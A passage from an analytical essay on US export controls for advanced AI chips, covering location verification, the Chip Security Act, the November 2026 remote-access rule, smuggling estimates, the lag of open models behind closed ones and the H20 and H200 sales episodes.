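Like the provider of a hosted model, a provider of rented computing can monitor its customers but cannot recover what they have already taken away. Monitoring may let it act before a large training run ends. A chip seller normally learns nothing after delivery. Location checks and built-in licences are attempts to give the seller some of the knowledge and control that a rental provider has.

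### Checking where a chip is

Location verification relies on signal travel time. A trusted server sends the chip a short message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

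Burga writes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the method locates a chip to within tens or hundreds of miles and reveals nothing about the customer's work. It can use functions that advanced chips already have. Dorsey notes in a 2026 Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, described the chip-tracking requirements in a proposed US law as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing,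 and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it, so the evidence is one supporter's account.

Trade associations also want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the law, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would supply the evidence. It adds that chips already report their temperature and power consumption, so reporting location would take little extra software. The demand is circular, but a trial across a few dozen data centres in different countries would answer much of the industry's objection without a worldwide mandate.

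An owner can defeat the check by taking the chips offline or by faking their location. Going offline is easy, but a chip that stops responding attracts attention. Burga considers faking much harder at scale, because the smuggler would have to extract the secret key from each chip and install it in a device near the server. The check doesn't stop the chip from working in either case, but it helps officials identify which dealers and buyers to investigate and whose next order to refuse.

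### Licences inside the chip

Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants export rules to depend on such features. When Burga wrote, the rules on paper allowed a firm in many countries to import up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $42.5 million, each year without a licence. Burga would cut the limit to 200 in less trusted countries but keep it at 1,700 for chips that earn a "High Security" certificate.

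To earn the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show that its product either lets officials verify its location regularly or becomes much less useful if moved to a forbidden country or put to a forbidden use. Tampering with the feature would also have to be expensive or easy to detect. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when the US government exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the exporter encrypted it to a strict standard. The large American cloud companies now advertise that they meet that standard. Burga wants such rules to set a security goal and leave the engineering to the firms.

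Offline licensing could make a chip less useful after export. The chip needs a new digital permit at intervals, which the owner can load without connecting the chip to the internet. If the issuer stops renewing the permit, the chip runs slowly or not at all. The issuer could then cut off a sold chip almost as easily as a rented one. But Burga warns that some features beyond location checks may need years of research before they are secure. The proposed certificates are also only partly reversible. If officials found a flaw and revoked a certificate, they could restrict the next shipment, but chips already abroad would still have the flaw.

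In its 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, Nvidia opposed any remote shut-off, arguing that hackers and hostile states would exploit it. The risk is serious because one stolen signing key could let an attacker disable chips in hospitals, banks and research laboratories in many countries at once. A location check carries less risk because it gives nobody a way to stop the chip.

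Buyers may also refuse chips that a foreign government can trace or disable. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shut-off functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. A friendly country could reasonably worry that Washington would disable its chips during a trade dispute. A feature that makes a sale easier to reverse can thus make buyers less willing to depend on the seller, and that dependence is one of the main things the seller hopes to gain from diffusion.

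Burga does not think such features would make it safe to export advanced chips to China or Russia, because a determined state could get round them. They would mostly help with allies and neutral countries, where the main fear is that someone will pass the chips on. Within those limits, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund plausibly argues that location checks would help exporters. Without them, it says, officials have to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and looser rules that let many chips reach China. Exporters would benefit only if officials approved more exports once they could check where the chips are.

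### What Congress and the Commerce Department have done

By early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of check but had not done so. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the effort became more urgent after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

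The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could choose signal-based location checks or settle for periodic audits of the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who can predict an audit has time to move incriminating equipment, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits.

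The Senate version is stricter. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, it requires location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of how to prevent tampering and verify what a chip is used for. Commerce could then require further mechanisms within two years. Only this later stage might produce chips that a government can partly take back.

Supporters have been trying to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, together with the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported the plan in July. On 12 November, after what Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) calls a spy scandal, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the measures for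 the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that this was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, and that leaders could publish its text within days.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, has meanwhile attached conditions to chip sales without requiring changes to the chips. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, covers chips such as the H200. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an independent American laboratory must test every shipment before export, and exporters must submit lists of intended remote users. These conditions help BIS judge a sale beforehand but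 give it little control over a chip after delivery.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company's data centre is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing over a network fell outside its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

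Companies built businesses on this distinction. Megaspeed, for example, filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing to Chinese technology groups, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would regulate remote access directly, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

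The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then used its existing powers to issue *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule still regulates the chips, although commentators often say that it treats remote access as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere abroad that provides large amounts of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" to mean AI, not specifically AI that outpaces humans.

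Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives BIS's threshold for a large amount of computing as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H100s, less than a twentieth of the cluster Meta used for Llama 3. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several sites.

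The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the sale. Its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, because it does not regard them as a comparable threat.

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. They can ship to American-owned companies there without a licence if they report the transactions. BIS has also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it never enforced. The repeal removes the export-control category for model weights that the rule had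 created.

Operators that already served such customers before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January, but the rule applies in the meantime. This deadline is the nearest the United States has come to taking back chips that are already abroad. BIS cannot remove a server from a building in Malaysia, so it threatens to withhold the next generation of chips. Under the assumptions used above, an operator that gets no new chips loses more than half the weight of its fleet in a year, so the threat is strong against any company that wants to stay in the business. It is much weaker against an operator that can buy Chinese chips or plans to leave the market. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable.

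The rule's licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company renting chips that never left the United States. The House bill would close that gap by bringing remote access under export law.

Disagreement within the government may also weaken enforcement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, inferred that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House made it act. If he is right, a reluctant department will handle the licence applications.

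By early December, cloud companies had been working under the rule for barely two weeks, so the reported effects are mostly changes in policy and compliance. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to verify their users' identity and location with a special tool. It also promised to apply the licensing rule to data centres worldwide that supply computing to restricted countries, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. That would help them stay below the threshold, but their data centres would run less efficiently than as a single pool.

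## How withholding loses effect over time

The November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips but leaves other routes open, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips. These companies also need less computing each year to reach a given level of AI capability. How long withholding stays worthwhile depends on how fast these routes work, and the evidence is good for some and almost absent for others.

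### The decay model

Let s(t) stand for the remaining effect of denial t years after it begins, meaning the share of the feared harm that withholding can still prevent. The simplest assumption is that s shrinks by the same proportion every year:

s(t) = s₀ × e^(−kt)

Here s₀ is the share of the feared harm that denial could prevent on the first day, which is less than 1 if the rival already has a partial substitute, and k is the rate of decay. The half-life, the time it takes s to halve, is 0.69 divided by k. Commey's assumed rate of 0.95 a year gives a half-life of almost nine months. The same formula gives k if the half-life is known. If a control prevented 60 per cent of the feared harm at the start and 30 per cent 18 months later, its half-life is 18 months and k is about 0.46 a year.

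When a rival has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. Suppose its own research contributes 0.5 a year, distillation 0.4 and theft 0.1. The total is 1.0, which gives a half-life of a little over eight months. A holder that stopped distillation completely would lengthen the half-life to 14 months, but the decay would continue.

I made up those three rates. Researchers have measured quantities related to k, such as how many months one group of models trails another, but not k itself. I also assumed the rate is constant, and some of the evidence fits that assumption badly.

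### Rivals' own research and the lag in months

The best public measure of how quickly others catch up is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. This lag reflects the combined effect of research and other routes, such as distillation and smuggled chips.

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and looked back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It also tried a stricter rule that required the open model to score higher than the closed one. Epoch AI separately compared Chinese with American models. The two comparisons largely overlap, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

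*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, using a different index and counting from the day each model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Launch-day figures therefore understate the usual lag, which grows by a day every day until the next strong release.

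The choice of benchmarks matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (two of them private) in five fields. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas the results DeepSeek chose to publish implied a lag of about two months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found much longer lags on private tests than on public ones. Epoch AI's plausible explanation is that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests.

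| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, by type of benchmark | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 (private) |
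| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of open-weight models in hacking at the four to seven months already mentioned, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The low end of the current range comes from 70 self-contained tasks, and the high end from simulated attacks on whole networks, for which the institute has fewer tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

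You can't always tell from a model's lag in months whether it has a particular dangerous skill. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code on the target. The strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Yet K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten.

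Treating a lag as the average wait for a substitute converts it into a decay rate. A four-month lag gives a k of 3 per year and a half-life of under three months, and an eight-month lag gives a k of 1.5 per year and a half-life of five and a half months. Both rates are faster than Commey assumes. But the lag is measured from when a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company that keeps its best model private probably has longer before a substitute appears than these figures suggest.

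The smooth curve is also misleading for any single capability. Withholding keeps most of its effect until someone publishes an adequate open model, then loses nearly all of it against anyone who can run that model. The curve works better as an average over many capabilities, or as the odds that withholding will still be effective at a given time, estimated before anyone knows when such a model will be published.

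### Distillation and theft

The evidence shows that distillation happens on a large scale, but not how much it helps. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Measuring how much these attempts helped would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied answers and one without, and no company has published such a comparison.

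Something closer to a test came in the autumn of 2026, when American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all took action against distillation. For about two months, Chinese companies released nothing that attracted much notice. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) reports that some people took this as proof that Chinese models depended on copying. She Zongming calls K3.1 Pro, which was released next, the most direct counterexample. Moonshot says that K3's earlier jump came from the company's own changes to the model's architecture.

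The episode is inconclusive. Moonshot could have used answers that it or others had collected before the defences tightened, and K3.1 Pro's gains came from the later stages of training, where a stronger model's answers are most useful. But if distillation produced most of those gains, three months is a surprisingly short time between K3 and a much better successor.

Theft is even harder to measure, because a successful thief has good reason to hide it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Ding had begun copying them in 2022, but Google didn't find out until late 2023, and until then it would have overestimated how well its secrecy was working. A thief with stolen design files still has much engineering to do, whereas stolen weights would end denial for that thief at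 once. The model therefore represents theft best as a small chance each year that s suddenly collapses.

### Falling training costs

Rivals also catch up because the same ability takes less computing to produce each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, though OpenAI has not published the figure. Epoch estimates 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, which was published 21 months later and scores higher on Epoch's index. That is less than a sixth as much, so the computing needed to reach GPT-4's level halved about every eight months, or faster. One pair of models is weak evidence, and DeepSeek could learn from work that others had published in the meantime. But *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also estimates about eight months, based on a much larger set of models.

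Running a model gets easier too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year.

Falling costs make it harder to deny others a fixed ability, such as helping with a particular weapon. They do not necessarily shrink the leaders' advantage, because leaders also use the improvements that lower costs and have more chips to apply them to. A government that fears one dangerous threshold should therefore assume a faster decay in the effect of withholding than one that mainly wants to stay ahead.

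### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the most carefully estimated of these routes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) calculates the total twice in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work.

One calculation starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then raises it to account for undetected cases, assuming that the public record captures about a quarter of the total. The median result is 530,000. The other calculation multiplies the number of black-market dealers inside China by the chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. It gives about 700,000.

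Epoch combines the two to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which Epoch puts anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. It based its middle figure partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are a reasonable starting point but weak evidence about chips in particular.

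On the median estimate, smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's AI computing, and the rest was bought legally or made domestically. Even with the smuggled computing, China would have had less than a tenth of the world's total. The controls were leaking badly, but they still kept China well below the share it would presumably have bought on an open market.

Newer figures suggest more smuggling since then. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis, show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so the number of chips depends on the model. If they were all H100s, which use about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 million chips. If they were mostly Blackwells, Nvidia's next generation, the same power would supply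 closer to 2 million H100-equivalents. Both results are above Epoch's median, but SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year after Epoch's count ends. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to the founder of the rental company Megaspeed. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, an export blacklist, according to Shilov's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026).

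Smuggling also responds to policy. Epoch estimates that it tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. It grew partly because in April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a chip China had been buying legally in large numbers. When Washington lifted that restriction in July, black-market demand seemed to fall. A tighter rule can thus prevent more legal sales but also lose effect faster, which a constant k cannot represent.

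### Chinese chips and the machines that make them

Huawei's Ascend line is China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia, and estimates of its output differ widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that it could make millions. Some of the difference probably comes from how chips are counted, since Huawei's 910C joins two processor dies in one package. Press reports that September said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Each has roughly four-fifths of the computing power of an H100, so the plan amounted to about as much computing power as smugglers brought into China in 2025, by Epoch's median estimate.

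Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system that links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Each has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's and delivers almost twice the computing power. It also uses about four times as much electricity, which matters less in China than in countries where power is short.

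A data centre for the AI company Z.ai is the largest sign that this approach can work. James (2026) reports in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai has finished the site using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it by July. If those chips are about as efficient as the 910C, the full site would provide about as much computing power as an Nvidia site less than half its size.

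A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is one limit on how fast China can make more AI chips. This memory consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis expected memory to become Huawei's bottleneck in 2026. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use memory of its own design, but making millions of stacks is harder than designing them.

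The other shortage is chipmaking equipment. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to ship them to China. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older machines, which need more steps and waste more chips. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process still fell short of the one Taiwan's TSMC had used for mass production since 2020. Reuters reported the same month that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

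### Why the rate is not constant

A lead in models may last months and a lead in chipmaking equipment a decade, so a single k for "denial" averages over leads of very different lengths. Suppose half of what denial prevents depends on withholding models, with a half-life of four months, and half on withholding equipment, with a half-life of five years. After one year, s would be 50 per cent of its starting value. An official who inferred a one-year half-life for denial would expect 12.5 per cent to remain after three years, but 33 per cent would remain, nearly all of it due to the equipment controls. Early measurements are therefore likely to make the whole policy look shorter-lived than its most durable part.

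The effect of withholding chips can increase for a while. When developers needed computing mainly to train a model, a rival could save up for one large training run. Now they also need it to run AI agents for millions of customers, generate training data and try out new ideas, so a shortage of chips restricts more of their work. Withholding the same number of chips then has a larger effect, and k is negative until supply catches up. Efficiency gains reduce the effect. UK AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro got less far.

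### Do controls build up the rival's industry?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls hasten their own loss of effect, because a country that cannot buy chips has to learn to make them. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, declared the controls a failure less than a year after the United States introduced them, when Huawei put an advanced SMIC chip into a phone. The argument has considerable merit. Chinese AI companies once bought Nvidia chips almost by default. Many now have to get Huawei's chips working, which gives Huawei revenue and thousands of engineers who report faults and write software for its chips. Z.ai, which is on the American blacklist, could hardly have built its data centre without Huawei's chips. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

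But China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the export controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan a year later. The demand for smuggled chips also weakens the critics' case. Epoch notes that these chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that much or go to that trouble if Huawei's chips were nearly as good and easy to get.

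Chinese companies have mostly described the controls as a real constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to a shortage of computing. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' orders used up most of his team's computing, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. These companies would gain from looser controls, and a shortage gives them a convenient excuse for trailing their American rivals. But DeepSeek had little to gain from understating its own model in a technical report.

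Part of the disagreement comes from treating all controls alike. Withholding finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia, while withholding equipment and memory limits how many chips they can make for those customers. The critics' argument is strongest against chip controls on their own. If the equipment controls hold, Huawei has more demand than it can meet, and the extra demand does little to speed its progress for now. But if China gets its own EUV machines working around 2030, its chipmakers will be ready to use them, with a large home market and years of practice.

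## Can withholding be relaxed? Chips, satellites and encryption

The second premise of the asymmetry argument is that a holder can stop withholding whenever it likes. This is nearly always true in law, and the United States has repeatedly relaxed its controls on AI chips. But the argument also depends on early withholding being a minor mistake, which is true only if selling later restores the customers, income and influence that the holder gave up.

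The *lasting cost of denial*, φ, is the share of the benefits of diffusion that the holder loses for good even if it later lifts the control:

φ = 1 − (benefits after the control ends) / (benefits over the same period if there had never been a control)

If a country would have bought $10 billion of chips a year without the control, but buys $6 billion a year once sales are legal again, φ is 0.4. This excludes the holder's losses while the control is in force. The denominator, here $10 billion, is always a guess, because nobody can observe the market that would have existed without the control.

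### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 US officials privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The full rules, issued on 7 October, covered chips and chipmaking machines and set a presumption that licence applications would be refused. Jake Sullivan had said three weeks earlier that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. According to The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, the government wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire H100s.

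Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. After the Commerce Department banned those in October 2023, Nvidia designed a third, weaker chip, the H20. Nvidia's revenue from China still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent.

Until then Washington had only tightened. Since 2025 it has loosened three times, and the results differ sharply.

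The first was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with most in the middle one. Countries facing caps included India, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore. In May, just before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it. O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) gives the official reasons as lost innovation, lost market access and strained diplomacy, and notes that the 2022 and 2023 limits on China stayed in place.

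Sales to the capped countries continued, so φ was close to zero. That is weak evidence for the second premise, since the holder had not yet withheld anything. Some uncertainty remained after the rule ended. Officials promised a replacement, and in the summer of 2026 Nvidia was still telling investors that its scope and timing were unclear.

### The H20

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the government said it would grant the licences, and in August it began doing so in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue.

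The H20 ban is an unusually clean test of whether withholding can be reversed, because it lasted only about three months and the chip and the customers were the same before and after. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter the ban took effect, before it began. Under the new licences it sold about $60 million.

In the meantime, Beijing had summoned Nvidia over the H20's alleged shut-off functions and discouraged companies from buying the chip. In September China's antitrust authority issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products, which US rules required it to do. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said on television that July that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Press reports said the remark offended Chinese leaders, and it also gave Chinese buyers good reason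 to look for another supplier.

The episode does not show that the ban caused the refusal. China wanted its own chips long before 2025, and Beijing might have turned against the H20 anyway once Huawei could supply enough chips. But Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth of the H20 only weeks before the ban, and their government had not stopped them.

### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the United States. The Commerce Department wrote this into a rule in January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) sets out the terms. Officials now judge applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 (about a third above the H200's) and its memory bandwidth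 is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need.

Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau are also capped at half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The cap stops growing when Americans stop buying the chip, and American data centres were already moving on from the H200. Officials still presume denial of licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, such as one in Singapore.

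In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cited an estimate that the cap would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. They predicted that Beijing would not let in all of the H200s. Chinese regulators were already approving imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and Tang and Tran expected H200s to be a stopgap while domestic production grew.

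That forecast held up well.

| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| The most that the American cap allowed, by the estimate of February 2026 | Just under 1 million |
| The most that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large internet companies, as reported in November | About 10,000 |
| Held in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, as reported in November | About 600,000 |

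The last three figures come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, more than three times Nvidia's reported licensed sales. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so legal shipments there should mostly appear in those sales. Either the figure is too high or many of the chips arrived by another route.

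Washington began issuing licences in February 2026 and approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In the quarter to July, licensed H200s made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. In the next quarter they brought in $2.4 billion, about 2 per cent of the total. On 17 November, Nvidia executive Colette Kress told analysts that the company was no longer shipping the chips to China and that its forecast included none. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

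Several reasons are plausible. Beijing was still blocking large imports, and Congress was moving towards a ban. Every chip incurs a 25 per cent tariff when it enters the United States for its required inspection, and Nvidia says it has not been able to pass any of the tariff on to customers. Nvidia had also just set up a board committee on national security and export controls. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes one Chinese analyst who expects the committee to lead to "self-imposed restrictions".

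The zero forecast means little by itself. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also forecast no Chinese data-centre revenue in August. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion. The decision to stop shipping means more. One government can start denying chips alone, but ending the denial takes the agreement of the seller, its government and the buyer's government. Beijing withheld its agreement for the H20. It mostly did the same for the H200, and Nvidia then stopped shipping.

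### How much of the market came back

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had gone from 95 per cent to zero, according to Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia's China Market, CEO Says* (2025). Huang later said the export controls had "already largely backfired". He had campaigned against them for years, so his account needs checking against the numbers.

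China's 2024 share of Nvidia's revenue, 13 per cent, gives a rough estimate of φ. At that share, China would have supplied about $15 billion of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia earned in the quarter to October 2026. Licensed sales were $2.4 billion, about a sixth of that $15 billion, which would put φ near 0.84.

Several things are wrong with that figure. The 13 per cent includes gaming and workstation products, which Nvidia can still sell to China. The share was also falling before 2025, partly because of earlier controls and partly because other markets were growing fast. Chinese companies also still want Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful graphics card that needs no licence, at a list price above $35 billion in total. If Nvidia delivered them over a year, sales would be almost $9 billion a quarter,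 more than half of the $15 billion. Prices on the unofficial market also suggest continuing demand. By the end of October a server with eight H200s was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

Chinese companies want the chips, but their government is restricting purchases. Nvidia's loss is therefore less permanent than Huang's figure of zero suggests, since Beijing could lift its restriction as quickly as Washington lifted its own. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better Nvidia chips. If so, the restriction will last until Chinese chips are good enough, and companies will then have less reason to return to Nvidia.

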